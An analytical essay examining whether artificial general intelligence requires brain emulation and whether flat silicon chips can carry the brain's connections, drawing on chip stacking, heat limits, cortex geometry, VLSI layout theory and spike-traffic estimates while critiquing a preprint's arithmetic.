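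Old video games give a rough idea of how much more computing power a perfect copy needs than a good one. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, PCs running at 25 megahertz could play its games well enough, with a few glitches and some patches for particular games. In 2011, a programmer who wanted a perfect copy of the console struggled to get it to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC. The perfect copy took about 120 times the clock speed of the good one, and the difference in computing power was even larger because newer processors do more with each tick. Copying every transistor takes still more computing power. In 2011, the fastest computers could not run *Pong*, a game from 1972, that way at full speed.

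An emulation of a brain would also copy the brain's solutions to problems that chips don't have. Signals travel slowly along nerve fibres, and Byrnes thinks the whole cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, is largely a way to cope with the delay. This is his own theory, and it could be wrong. He guesses that sensibly written software would need about a hundredth of the computing power of a simulation of neurons doing the same job, but he admits he has no justification for the number.

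The calculator example has an important weakness. We know exactly what a calculator does, so we can write a program that does the same thing, but nobody can describe what a brain does in nearly that much detail. If you found a chip and had no idea what it computed, copying it transistor by transistor might be your best option.

Machine learning offers a way around this problem. Nobody can write down the rules for recognising a face, but a neural network can learn to do it from labelled photographs. Engineers need examples or a way to score the network's answers, but they don't need to know how people recognise faces. So whether AGI requires an emulation depends on whether training can produce everything that people can do.

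### What have ordinary chips done without copying a brain?

Training has already produced some abilities, such as playing chess, that people once thought required something close to general intelligence. Byrnes quotes Paul Christiano, who said in 2018 that beating people at chess takes a much smaller brain than an insect's. Byrnes found this plausible, estimating that a superhuman chess program has fewer than 50 million adjustable numbers, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses.

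The best example now is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It is about prime numbers, such as 7 and 13, which no smaller whole number except 1 divides evenly. There are 25 primes up to 100, and they become rarer among larger numbers. A formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number, and the hypothesis puts a tight limit on how wrong the estimate can be.

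On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It also covers a more general version of the hypothesis. He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

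The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code compiled, that it proved the right statement, and that several independent checking programs accepted it. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he found no errors.

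Claude runs on data-centre chips of the kind that Mishra considers structurally wrong for emulating a brain. It is a neural network, but it resembles a brain only loosely. Neural networks borrow from neuroscience the idea of simple units that add up weighted inputs. Nobody copied Claude's connections from a map of a real brain, and its units don't fire spikes. Chirimuuta says that networks like this capture only a tiny part of what matters in a brain. If she is right, Claude lacks almost everything that matters in a brain, and it still helped to solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years.

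A defender of the premise could reply that a human brain was involved throughout, and the proof is indeed not an example of AI working alone. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, starting with an easier version of the problem and steering the work towards a version in which he might combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). But in October OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, and Torres notes that most of them came from a single prompt. Those results are less famous but needed much less human help.

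Claude learned its mathematics from things people wrote, and the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. A skeptic could raise this as another objection, but human mathematicians also learn from books and papers, and nothing about learning from text requires three-dimensional wiring.

The proof refutes the idea that original intellectual work at the highest level needs hardware like a brain, but it doesn't refute the premise that AGI needs such hardware. Chess turned out to require much less general intelligence than people expected, and the same may be true of mathematics, where a computer can check whether the answer is right. AI might still need brain-like hardware for abilities it has not yet acquired.

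### Could what AI still lacks depend on the brain's design?

The best defence of the premise starts from the fact that the brain is the only known system that combines broad abilities, learning from little data and low power use. Each time AI has mastered a task, it has still lacked other abilities. For example, it cannot yet learn a job over several months as an employee does. Perhaps the missing abilities all depend on some feature of the brain that AI companies have not copied.

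Byrnes takes a version of this possibility seriously, although he thinks a single gaming PC could probably run an AGI. He says the most likely way he could be badly wrong is that the brain uses an important principle of intelligence that AI researchers will miss. They might still reach AGI without it, but they would need vastly more computing power. That would be a good reason to study the brain, and to expect AGI to be expensive and perhaps late.

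It is a much weaker reason to think that engineers must emulate a brain. People can discover a principle and then use it in another form. Aeroplanes have wings because birds do, but they don't have feathers. If neuroscientists worked out how the brain learns so much from so little, programmers could try to write the method into software for ordinary chips. Emulation would be necessary only if nobody could separate the method from the details of the tissue. Chirimuuta gives an argument that nobody can, but Mishra gives none.

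We also can't tell from a single example which of its features matter. Every system with human-level general intelligence so far has been three-dimensional, but also wet, made of cells, and in need of sleep. Before 1903, animals were the only heavier-than-air things that had made controlled, powered flights, but that was no evidence that flight required muscles. Crows solve difficult puzzles without the six-layered cortex of mammals, which is a little evidence that intelligence doesn't require one particular brain design. But crow brains are three-dimensional too, so we can't learn from them whether the third dimension matters.

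The brain's three advantages aren't equally relevant to AGI. Low power matters least, because no common definition of AGI limits power use. A machine that matched people at every intellectual task would be AGI even if it used a megawatt. Learning from little data matters more, because many jobs don't come with much data. Breadth matters most, because it is what the "general" in AGI means, and language models have become much broader without becoming any more like brains.

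The premise that AGI requires emulating a brain is unproven and probably false. It would look more plausible if AI progress stalled for years on the same few abilities, despite better algorithms and far more computing power. The hardware claim would then matter more too, because people who expect AGI eventually often reason that engineers can copy a brain if everything else fails, since brains clearly work. If flat chips can't run the copy at a feasible cost, engineers would need different hardware first.

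## How flat are chips, and how three-dimensional is the brain?

Flat chips might be unable to emulate a brain even if AGI doesn't require an emulation. The claim that they can't assumes that chips are two-dimensional and brains are three-dimensional, which is only partly accurate. A chip's transistors lie in one flat layer, but its wiring doesn't, and manufacturers can put a stack of up to 16 memory chips beside it. Much of the brain is a thin folded sheet.

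### A chip in cross-section

Most of a chip's thickness is blank silicon. *Characterization of heat transfer in 3D CMOS structures* (2025) describes a chip whose silicon is 254 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) thick. The transistors sit in a single layer at the very top of the silicon. Above them are nine layers of copper wiring, which reach a height of about 6.9 µm, and then a layer of aluminium about 2.8 µm thick. Insulation between the layers lets wires cross without touching, and short vertical links connect one layer to another.

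TSMC, the biggest contract chipmaker, can print a chip of up to about 830 square millimetres in one piece, according to AnandTech's *TSMC's 3D Stacked SoIC Packaging Making Quick Progress*. A square chip of that size is 29 mm wide. If its working layers were 10 µm thick, they would be roughly as thin relative to their width as a sheet of A4 paper, so it is fair to call the chip flat.

Newer chips have more wiring. Intel's 18A process puts 10 to 16 metal layers above the transistors and another six below them, Wccftech reports. To make the lower layers, Intel turns the wafer (the disc of silicon that holds the chips) upside down, polishes away almost all the remaining silicon, and builds the power wiring on the exposed side, according to AnandTech's *Intel Details PowerVia Chipmaking Tech*. This design leaves more room for signals on the front and, Intel (2026) says, shrinks blocks of circuitry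 by 6–11%. But the chip still has only one layer of transistors, with wiring above and below it.

### Stacked memory

Memory is stacked much higher. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that are each 30 to 50 µm thick. According to Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips*, the HBM4 standard allows up to 16 of these chips in a stack 775 µm high, about the thickness of a bank card. Samsung already ships stacks of 12.

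The chips in a stack are connected by through-silicon vias, copper wires that run straight down through the silicon. To make one, a manufacturer etches a hole perhaps 5 µm wide and 50 µm deep, lines it with insulation and fills it with copper. The manufacturer then grinds down the back of the chip until the copper shows, and adds a bump of solder to join the chip to the next one. In 2016, a single memory chip could already have more than 5,000 vias.

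The stacks usually sit next to the processor, on a slab of silicon that contains the wiring between them. This wiring is so fine that an HBM4 stack can use 2,048 data lines, while an ordinary memory module has 64. The stack can move about 2 terabytes a second, 40 times as much as the module.

Hybrid bonding joins chips without solder bumps, which take up space. The manufacturer polishes two chips until they are almost perfectly flat, presses them together and heats them, so that copper pads on the two surfaces swell and join. Halving the spacing between pads makes room for four times as many connections. Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) gives the spacing several companies have reached.

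| Type of joint | Spacing | Connections per mm² | Who has done it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solder bumps | 30 µm | 1,100 | SK hynix, in memory stacks |
| Hybrid bonding | 9 µm | 12,000 | Intel, in a server processor |
| Hybrid bonding | 6 µm | 28,000 | TSMC, in its current process |
| Hybrid bonding, one chip at a time | 1 µm | 1 million | CEA-Leti, in research |
| Hybrid bonding, whole wafers | 0.2 µm | 25 million | Imec and EV Group, in research |

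The densities in the table are calculated from the spacing alone. Some connections carry power, so fewer are available for signals. TSMC's 2026 figure for two chips bonded face to face is about 14,000 signals per square millimetre. An older TSMC roadmap, compiled by AnandTech, had the spacing falling to 3 µm in 2027, but the company now expects 4.5 µm by 2029.

### Can logic go upwards too?

AMD and Intel already sell processors in which one chip full of circuitry sits on another. A more ambitious method, monolithic 3D integration, builds each new layer directly on top of the last rather than joining finished chips. This allows much finer vertical wiring, but making ordinary silicon transistors takes temperatures that would ruin the wiring underneath.

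In December 2025, engineers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and other universities presented a chip that avoids this problem by using different materials for the upper layers. These layers contain carbon nanotube transistors and memory that stores data as electrical resistance. The team built them at 415°C or below, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Technical Session at IEDM* (2025). The chip read data and did calculations four times as fast as a flat one with the same footprint. In simulations, taller versions were up to 12 times as fast, according to Stanford University's *Researchers unveil groundbreaking 3D chip to accelerate AI* (2025).

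This was the first such chip from a commercial factory to show clear gains. But the factory used 90- and 130-nanometre technology, which the leading manufacturers had moved past by about 2006. The flat chip in the comparison used the same kind of silicon, so the fourfold gain doesn't mean the new chip can compete with a modern GPU.

Extra layers also help logic less than they help memory. A memory chip repeats one simple cell billions of times, and many cells can share a wire, but the transistors in a processor need their own irregular connections. *Breaking the Myth of Four-Tier Stacked Transistors for Logic* (2026) compares a design with four tiers of transistors to one with two. The four-tier cells are nominally 40% shorter, but with the wiring included, the circuit is only 12.8% smaller and runs 10.9% slower.

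### Heat and faults

Heat is the most basic limit on stacking. Every part of a stack produces heat, but the heat can leave only through the surface. Doubling a block's width, depth and height gives it eight times the heat output but only four times the surface area.

A stack that keeps the same footprint does even worse. Suppose every layer produces the same amount of heat and all of it leaves through the top. The top layer passes on the heat of the whole stack, the second layer passes on the heat of all but one layer, and so on. The temperature difference between the bottom layer and the cooler is therefore proportional to 1 + 2 + 3 + ... + n for a stack of n layers. It is 10 times as large for four layers as for one, and 55 times as large for ten.

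In real stacks, manufacturers thin the layers so that heat can escape upwards, but thin silicon spreads heat sideways from a hot spot less well, as *Opportunities and Challenges for 3D Systems and Their Design* (2025) explains. The insulation around the wires also blocks heat. Better materials help only up to a point. *Resolving the Thermal Labyrinth inside 3D-IC Stacks* (2026) simulates two stacked chips made on silicon, silicon carbide or diamond. Diamond conducts heat extremely well, but it improved only slightly on silicon carbide, partly because the heat still had to get through the wiring and the bond between the chips.

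Imec, a Belgian research institute, simulated a GPU with four memory stacks on top of it instead of around it. The GPU reached 141.7°C, far too hot to work, compared with 69.1°C in the usual arrangement, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025). Imec lowered the temperature to 70.8°C with several changes, including cooling from both sides and halving the GPU's clock speed. The lower clock speed made AI training steps 28% slower, but the package still did more work for its size than the flat version. So engineers can stack memory on a GPU if they run the circuits more slowly.

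The brain takes the same trade much further. *The Dimensionality Gap* puts the power of Nvidia's H100 GPU at about 700 watts. For a rough comparison, we can treat the GPU as a single chip of the largest printable size and the brain as a ball.

| | GPU | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 700 W | 20 W |
| Volume | 0.64 cm³ | 1,200 cm³ |
| Heat per cubic centimetre | 1,100 W | 0.017 W |
| Cooled surface | 8.3 cm² | 550 cm² |
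| Heat per square centimetre | 84 W | 0.04 W |

The GPU gives off over 2,000 times as much heat per square centimetre as the brain. About 1,900 such chips would fit into a ball with the volume of a brain, and they would draw 1.3 megawatts. To shed that heat through its surface, the ball would have to give off about 2,400 watts per square centimetre, more than a third of what the surface of the Sun emits. The brain is also better cooled, since blood carries heat away from the inside.

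Faults are the other main limit. Suppose each layer has a 95% chance of working and one bad layer ruins the whole stack. Then 44% of 16-layer stacks will work, but only 0.6% of 100-layer stacks. Manufacturers avoid much of this loss by testing chips first and stacking only the ones that work. Bonding whole wafers gives the finest connections, but manufacturers can't leave out the bad chips, so each one spoils the chip it is bonded to. The joints can also fail in hybrid bonding, where one particle smaller than a micrometre can hold the surfaces apart and break many connections.

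These problems are delaying taller memory. Manufacturers had expected to introduce hybrid bonding with HBM5, a later generation of memory. But *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing* (Chiang, 2026) reported in August that cost and the difficulty of controlling the process threatened that schedule, and that heat was becoming the memory industry's central bottleneck.

### Was Dettmers right about density?

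Tim Dettmers, commenting as tim_dettmers, raised his objections about heat and manufacturing in 2020. He thought the brain would always pack computation many orders of magnitude more densely than any classical computer. He also doubted that manufacturers would ever make stacked memory much more reliably, because their tools were already near their physical limits.

He was right that silicon packed as densely as a brain would overheat, at least for a solid block of GPUs. His argument is weaker for circuits that, like neurons, do very little most of the time, because heat depends on how often circuits switch as well as how tightly they are packed. But nobody has built a brain-sized block of such circuits. Even *The Dimensionality Gap*, which proposes stacking them, calls cooling more than ten layers an open engineering challenge.

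His claim about manufacturing looks worse. Stacked memory is now standard in AI accelerators, and SK hynix and Micron are spending $3.87 billion and $7 billion, respectively, on new plants to package it. Companies buy it even though it is still expensive. TrendForce estimates that one recent generation launched at a price premium of about 20% and expects a premium of more than 30% for HBM4. Flash memory, the kind that stores photos on a phone, now has more than 300 layers of cells in some products.

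By one measure, stacked memory is already denser than the brain. Samsung's 12-layer stack holds up to 36 gigabytes. If its footprint is about 1.2 square centimetres, it stores around 3 billion bits per cubic millimetre. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* (Karbowski, 2014) collects measurements showing about 310 million synapses in the same volume of human cortex. That is about ten bits of memory for every synapse. But a synapse also processes signals in place, while the memory has to send its data to a processor. Dettmers was talking about computation, and he may still be right about that.

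More importantly, a computer doesn't have to fit inside a skull. The 1,900 GPUs that would vaporise in a brain-sized ball would work in a data centre, with space between them for cooling, and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 50 times as many. Distance isn't a serious obstacle either. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres per second, or 10 centimetres per millisecond, while light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond.

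Dettmers anticipated this reply. He wrote that "networking scales abysmally", so a cluster has a maximum useful size, and that doubling the number of GPUs sometimes doubled the training time. He thought neural networks designed to spread better over many chips would gain only another one or two orders of magnitude. He has a point, since adding chips is useless if they spend all their time waiting for data from one another. But that limit depends on how much data the chips must exchange, and it would apply to cubic chips too.

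### The brain is partly a sheet

The cerebral cortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of our thinking and perceiving, is a sheet of grey matter 2 to 4 mm thick. Most of it has six layers, which differ in their cells and connections. The sheet looks like a solid lump because it is folded to fit inside the skull.

Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues (2013), in *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, cut the right half of a 65-year-old woman's cortex into 101 slices and measured its area as 940 square centimetres, more than half of it inside the folds. Two such halves would make a sheet about 43 cm square. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* reports a smaller average from brain scans, 1,555 square centimetres for both halves, or a sheet about 39 cm square. If the cortex and a chip were both scaled to the size of A4 paper, the cortex would be about 20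 pages thick and the working part of the chip would be one page thick.

Karbowski calls the geometry of the cortex "essentially two dimensional" because the cortex is much larger in bigger brains but not much thicker. A mouse's cortex is 0.8 mm thick. An elephant's has about 10,000 times the mass, so if it had the same shape, it would be about 21 times as thick, or 17 mm. It is actually about 3 mm thick.

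The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, is a folded sheet too. In *The human cerebellum has almost 80% of the surface area*, Sereno, Diedrichsen and colleagues (2020) found that it has almost 80% of the area of the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cortex. So most of the brain's neurons lie in these two sheets.

The cortex's long-distance wiring runs through the white matter beneath it, which consists largely of axons with a fatty insulation that speeds up their signals. These axons cut through the inside of the brain from one part of the sheet to another instead of following the folds. *The Dimensionality Gap* puts their total length at about 150,000 km, enough to circle the Earth nearly four times.

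Wiring fills most of the space. In the half-brain that Ribeiro and colleagues measured, white matter took up 222 cubic centimetres and grey matter 276, so white matter was 45% of the total. The grey matter is mostly wiring too. In mice and cats, axons fill about a third of it, and dendrites, the branches that receive signals, fill another third. If human cortex is similar, wiring and its insulation take up about four-fifths of the cortex and white matter together.

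### Does the brain save wire?

Since wire takes up so much room and takes energy to maintain, we would expect evolution to have kept it short. *Neocortical Axon Arbors Trade-off Material and Conduction Delay Conservation* compares real axons in the cortex with the shortest possible trees that would reach the same synapses. Only 14% of the axon's length was excess in one common type of neuron, and 24% in another. Running a separate wire from the cell to each synapse would have taken 40 to 50 times the length of the real axons. Judging by the title, the axons aren't even shorter because a slightly longer tree can deliver signals sooner.

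Neurons may save material by minimising their surface area rather than their total length. *Surface optimization governs the local design of physical networks* (Meng, Piazza and colleagues, 2026) found that 17% of the branching points in human neurons split into three instead of two. If neurons minimised only length, every branch would split into two. Minimising surface area fits their shapes better.

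Chip designers economise on wiring in a similar way. *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks* (Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues, 2010) compared a computer circuit with scans of human brains. In one set of scans, the average connection was 3 units long. Rewiring the same network at random would have raised the average to 12, and rewiring it to minimise length would have lowered it to 1.9. The circuit's connections were also shorter than random ones, though by a smaller margin.

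They also estimated a dimension for each pattern of connections by dividing the network into smaller and smaller pieces and counting how many connections crossed the cuts. A flat grid in which every point connects only to its neighbours has dimension 2, and a solid grid has dimension 3. The circuit had a dimension of about 3.8, and the brain 4.1 or 4.5, depending on the type of scan. Each network's connections were therefore too complex for a grid with the same number of physical dimensions, two for the circuit and three for the brain, so both use some longer wires. The comparison is crude, because the circuit had only 440 components and the scans divided the brain into at most 1,000 regions.

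### How accurate are the labels?

A processor's transistors are laid out essentially in two dimensions, but its wiring can have more than a dozen layers, and stacked memory is three-dimensional. The brain's long connections run in three dimensions, though the arrangement of neurons in the cortex is flatter.

The third dimension shortens the brain's longest connections. If we unfolded the cortex and spread the white matter evenly underneath, the white matter would add only about 2.4 mm to the thickness, making a mat about 5 mm thick and 43 cm wide. Points on opposite edges of the mat would be at least 43 cm apart, while no two points in a folded brain are much more than 17 cm apart. The longest connections would have to be much longer, so they would take up more space and deliver their signals later. But a flat sheet with crossing wires could still have all the same connections.

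## Can flat circuits carry the brain's connections?

Flat circuits can carry the brain's connections if many connections share each wire. The flat-chip argument is based on a real difficulty, because a chip with a separate wire for every synapse would be far too large. But a wire on a chip can carry about a billion bits a second, while an axon carries perhaps one spike a second, so one wire can carry the signals of a great many axons.

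### Could a flat machine do it at all?

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time, following a fixed list of rules. The tape has only one dimension, yet nobody has found a computer, flat or three-dimensional, that can solve a problem this machine couldn't solve with enough tape and time.

We can store a cube of cells, with 1,000 along each side, as one long line by numbering the cells row by row and layer by layer. Two cells that share a face in the cube will then be 1, 1,000 or a million places apart on the line. A machine that uses this line gets the same answers as a three-dimensional one, but it has to fetch some of the numbers from much further away. Hospital computers do something similar when they store a three-dimensional scan in memory, which is a numbered list of locations.

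So flatness can make an emulation slow or expensive, but not impossible in principle. Some people think the brain does things no computer can do. The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that mathematical insight is one of them. If he is right, a three-dimensional chip couldn't emulate the brain either.

*The Dimensionality Gap* also emphasizes that the brain's network is non-planar, meaning that it can't be drawn on paper without lines crossing. Even a network of five points, each joined to the other four, is non-planar. But wires on a chip can cross because they run in several layers, so a flat chip with enough area can hold any network.

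### How much area is enough?

The standard way to answer this question comes from Thompson's doctoral thesis, *A Complexity Theory for VLSI* (1980). It studies a network's bisection width, the smallest number of connections you have to cut to split the network into two equal halves. A chain of any length has a bisection width of 1, while a square grid with 1,000 points along each side has a bisection width of 1,000.

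Bisection width limits speed because all data sent between the two halves of a network has to cross the cut. If a million bits have to cross over 1,000 wires, and each wire carries one bit per clock tick, the transfer takes at least 1,000 ticks.

The bisection width also sets a minimum size for the chip. Any line that divides the chip's devices into two equal groups crosses at least that many wires. These wires have to fit side by side, so the chip must be roughly that many wires tall and, by the same reasoning, about that many wide. Thompson proved that a network with bisection width *w* needs an area of at least *w*²/4, where one unit of area is a square as wide as a single wire. If up to *k* wires can lie on top of one another, the minimum falls to *w*²/(4*k*²), so ten layers of wiring reduce it to a hundredth.

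We can try this on the brain, because anatomists know roughly how many fibres, or axons, join its two hemispheres. The main bundle, the corpus callosum, has more than 200 million, according to *Microstructurally Informed Subject-Specific Parcellation of the Corpus Callosum using Axonal Water Fraction*. Rosen and Halgren (2022), in *An estimation of the absolute number of axons*, got 260 million by multiplying the density of fibres in tissue samples by the size of the bundle in brain scans. With a different way of tracing fibres in the scans, they got 110 million. Smaller bundles also join the hemispheres, but 200 million is a reasonable round number.

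If each of these fibres had its own wire on a chip, with the wires 0.1 µm apart, Thompson's minimum area would be 100 square metres with one layer of wiring, or 1 square metre with ten. One square metre is the area of about 1,200 of the largest chips TSMC can print, which is a large but not impossible amount of silicon. However, this minimum allows only for the wires that cross the middle. Most of the brain's connections are much shorter, and giving each of them a wire would take far more space.

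### Why does a solid have more room?

In a flat square grid of *N* points, each side has *N*^(1/2) points, and a cut through the middle crosses one link in every row, or *N*^(1/2) links in all. In a cube of *N* points, each side has *N*^(1/3) points, and a cut through the middle crosses one link for every point on a square face, or *N*^(2/3) links. The cube therefore has *N*^(1/6) times as many links across its middle.

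| Points in the grid | Links across the middle, flat | Links across the middle, solid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 86 billion | 290,000 | 19 million | 66 |

A flat grid with as many points as the brain has neurons has one sixty-sixth as many links between its two halves as a solid grid of the same number of points. The flat-chip argument is right on this central point. The gap widens as the network grows, but very slowly, doubling only when the number of neurons increases 64-fold.

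*Three-Dimensional Circuit Layouts* (Leighton and Rosenberg, 1984) calculates how much a third dimension can reduce material and wire length when the network isn't a neat grid. For the networks of *N* devices that are hardest to lay out, a flat layout needs an area proportional to *N*² and a longest wire proportional to *N*. A solid layout needs a volume proportional to only *N*^(3/2) and a longest wire proportional to *N*^(1/2). For a million devices, the solid layout reduces both the material and the length of the longest wire by a factor of about a thousand, ignoring constants.

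They also found, to their surprise, that a layout with all its devices in one flat layer and only the wiring going upwards is nearly as compact as one with devices throughout. The two differ by at most a logarithmic factor, which grows very slowly. Ordinary chips already have their devices in one flat layer with the wiring above it.

Getting the full saving can take around *N*^(1/2) layers of wiring, or a thousand layers for a million devices. Even Intel's newest process has only about 20, so real chips get only a small part of that saving.

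These theorems also fit the brain imperfectly. They assume that each device has a few connections and that each wire joins two points, while a neuron has thousands of connections and its axon reaches many other neurons. Leighton and Rosenberg called the extension to wires with many endpoints "an inviting challenge". Flatness is still a disadvantage, but we can't work out from these theorems how large it would be for a brain.

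### Mishra's first barrier

Mishra tries to quantify this penalty with the communication barrier in *The Dimensionality Gap*. Mishra multiplies the ratio *N*^(1/6) by the fan-out of 7,000 and calls the result the number of extra data movements a flat machine must make.

For 86 billion neurons, the preprint incorrectly gives *N*^(1/6) as 660. The correct figure is about 66, since 66 to the sixth power is about 83 billion. The overhead should therefore be about 465,000, not the 4.6 million printed.

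The abstract has a different formula, *N*^(2/3) times the fan-out, which comes to about 136 billion. That is nearly 300,000 times the corrected figure. The formula in the abstract is presumably a mistake, because the derivation in the preprint supports *N*^(1/6).

The calculation also treats the formula's result as extra movements per neuron, when the formula gives extra movements per timestep for the whole machine. Mishra then multiplies by 10 billion firings a second, although he describes 100 billion neurons each firing 10 times a second, which would produce a trillion. His final figure is 4.6 × 10¹⁶ extra movements a second, which he compares with about 10¹² for a GPU. Some of these mistakes raise the apparent barrier and others lower it, so we can't learn much from the final figure.

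Multiplying by the fan-out is a mistake in reasoning, which is more serious than a mistake in arithmetic. Mishra assumes that a neuron's signal has to cross the middle of the machine once for every synapse it will reach. In the brain, a single axon carries each spike to the other hemisphere once and branches when it arrives. A computer can do the same by sending one message across and copying it on the far side.

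Mishra says that the overhead "cannot be eliminated by algorithm design", but copying spikes at the destination removes the factor of 7,000. Mishra's own optical hardware proposal depends on the same idea, since one beam of light would deliver a spike to many destinations at once. Electronic routers can copy messages too. Without the fan-out, only the factor of 66 remains of the barrier.

### Sharing the wires

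Multiplexing means sending many signals in turn over one wire, each labelled with its source or destination. The idea of using it for artificial brains is about 40 years old. In *How to Make a Billion Connections*, Bailey and Hammerstrom (1986) considered how to build a network of a million simple processors, each connected to a thousand others. In *Why VLSI implementations of associative VLCNs require connection multiplexing* (1988), they argued that sharing wires was more feasible than giving each connection its own, unless every connection was very short. A network that stores memories by association needs at least some long connections, so it would have to share wires.

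Bailey (1993) made rough estimates for this choice in *A VLSI Interconnect Strategy for Biologically Inspired Artificial Neural Networks*. He assumed wires 1 µm wide and 1 µm apart, and the easiest case, in which each processor connects only to its thousand nearest neighbours.

| | One wire per connection | Shared wires |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon needed | 86 m² | 2.1 m² |
| Average time for a message | 1.3 microseconds | 1.1 milliseconds |

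Sharing reduced the area by a factor of 40 and made messages more than 800 times slower, mostly because they had to queue. Bailey thought he could halve the area again and cut the delay by a factor of ten with broadcasting, in which a neuron sends one message for many others to pick up. He also noted that with sharing, a broken wire affects many connections, and the machine has to store and read addresses and uses more power.

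By his method, the area needed for separate wires grows with the cube of the number of connections per neuron. For 86 billion neurons with 7,000 connections each, the area is about 2,500 square kilometres, roughly the size of Luxembourg. Wires a tenth as wide would reduce this to 25 square kilometres. Letting wires branch as axons do would also help, but a flat chip can't provide an emulation with one wire for every synapse at a feasible cost.

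Most brain-like chips instead use a scheme called address-event representation, which *Neuromorphic electronic circuits for building autonomous cognitive systems* (2014) describes. Each neuron has a number, which the chip puts on a shared line when the neuron fires. If two neurons fire at the same moment, a small circuit delays one of the numbers. At the other end, a table lists which synapses the signal should reach. The message can be very short because it doesn't need to include the spike's size or shape, and its arrival time usually shows when the neuron fired.

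*The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent chip built around this scheme. It has 152 small processors and can run more than 150,000 simple neurons. A spike travels as a 40-bit packet, of which 32 bits are the label of the neuron that fired. A router on each chip looks up the label and forwards the packet to any combination of the chip's own processors and six neighbouring chips. One spike can therefore reach many destinations, and the routers copy the packet only where the paths divide.

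The router's table has only about 16,000 entries, far fewer than the number of neurons in a large machine. One entry can cover a group of neurons by ignoring some digits in their labels, so the scheme works best when neurons with similar destinations have similar labels. A brain with completely random wiring would be much harder to fit into the table.

We can check whether this chip's flat layout is a problem. The network that joins its processors can move 307 billion bits a second across the middle of the chip. Suppose 150,000 neurons each fire 10 times a second, every spike crosses the middle, and each spike takes a full 128-bit slot. The traffic is then 192 million bits a second, less than a thousandth of what the network can carry there.

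### How much traffic would a whole brain create?

The same calculation works for a whole brain. Each of the 86 billion neurons needs a different label, which takes 37 bits, since 36 bits provide only about 69 billion labels. If every neuron fires once a second and every spike crosses the middle of the machine, the traffic is 86 billion × 37 bits, or about 0.4 terabytes, a second. At 10 spikes a second, it is about 4 terabytes a second.

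In reality, very few spikes travel that far. Rosen and Halgren divided the cortex into 360 areas and estimated that about 2.4 billion axons run between them. They concluded that fewer than 22% of the cortex's pyramidal cells, its main type of long-distance neuron, send an axon outside their own area, and fewer than 11% send one beyond the neighboring areas. These estimates depend on brain scans that show only the relative strength of connections, and could be a few times too high or too low, but the white matter doesn't have room for many more axons of that thickness.

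| Which spikes cross | At 1 spike per second | At 10 spikes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Every spike in the brain | 0.4 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Spikes on axons between areas of the cortex (2.4 billion) | 11 GB/s | 110 GB/s |
| Spikes on fibres between the hemispheres (200 million) | 0.9 GB/s | 9 GB/s |

Nvidia's H100 GPU, released in 2022, can exchange about 900 gigabytes a second with other GPUs, counting both directions, and the next generation doubled that. The links of one H100 could carry every spike in the brain if each neuron fired once a second, and the links of five could carry them if each fired 10 times a second. The traffic between the hemispheres would use about 1% of the capacity of one GPU's links. Two areas of the cortex in the same hemisphere are joined by a median of 6,200 axons, and even at 10 spikes a second on each axon, that connection would need less capacity than a high-definition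 video stream.

If Mishra were right to multiply by the fan-out, 7,000 copies of every spike would have to cross the middle. At the lower firing rate, that would take about 2,800 terabytes a second, the combined link bandwidth of more than 3,000 H100s.

The factor of 66 came from comparing a simple flat grid with a simple solid one, but the brain has about ten times as many fibres across its middle as a solid grid of the same size. A flat grid with 86 billion points has 290,000 links across its middle, so each link would have to carry the signals of about 700 fibres. At 10 spikes a second per fibre, that is roughly 260,000 bits a second for each link. One of the short data lines between SpiNNaker2 chips carries a billion bits a second, thousands of times what each link would need, which more than makes up for the flat grid having fewer links.

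### Why is communication still a bottleneck?

Although spikes need little capacity, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) calls sending them between machines the main bottleneck in large simulations of simple neurons, whether the machines use GPUs or ordinary processors.

The messages are hard to send efficiently because they are tiny and go to many places. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes (separate computers) of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They split the work among about 295,000 processes, each of which had to send spikes to 19,000 others on average. A typical message was 357 bytes long, but a link reaches full speed only with messages of several thousand bytes. Sent individually, the messages would have used about 4.4% of the available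 capacity.

Even if GPU links were equally inefficient, a cluster could still carry a brain's spikes. Carrying every spike across the middle at 10 spikes a second would then take the links of about 100 H100s instead of five, and the smallest cluster that Mishra considers for an emulation has 10,000 GPUs.

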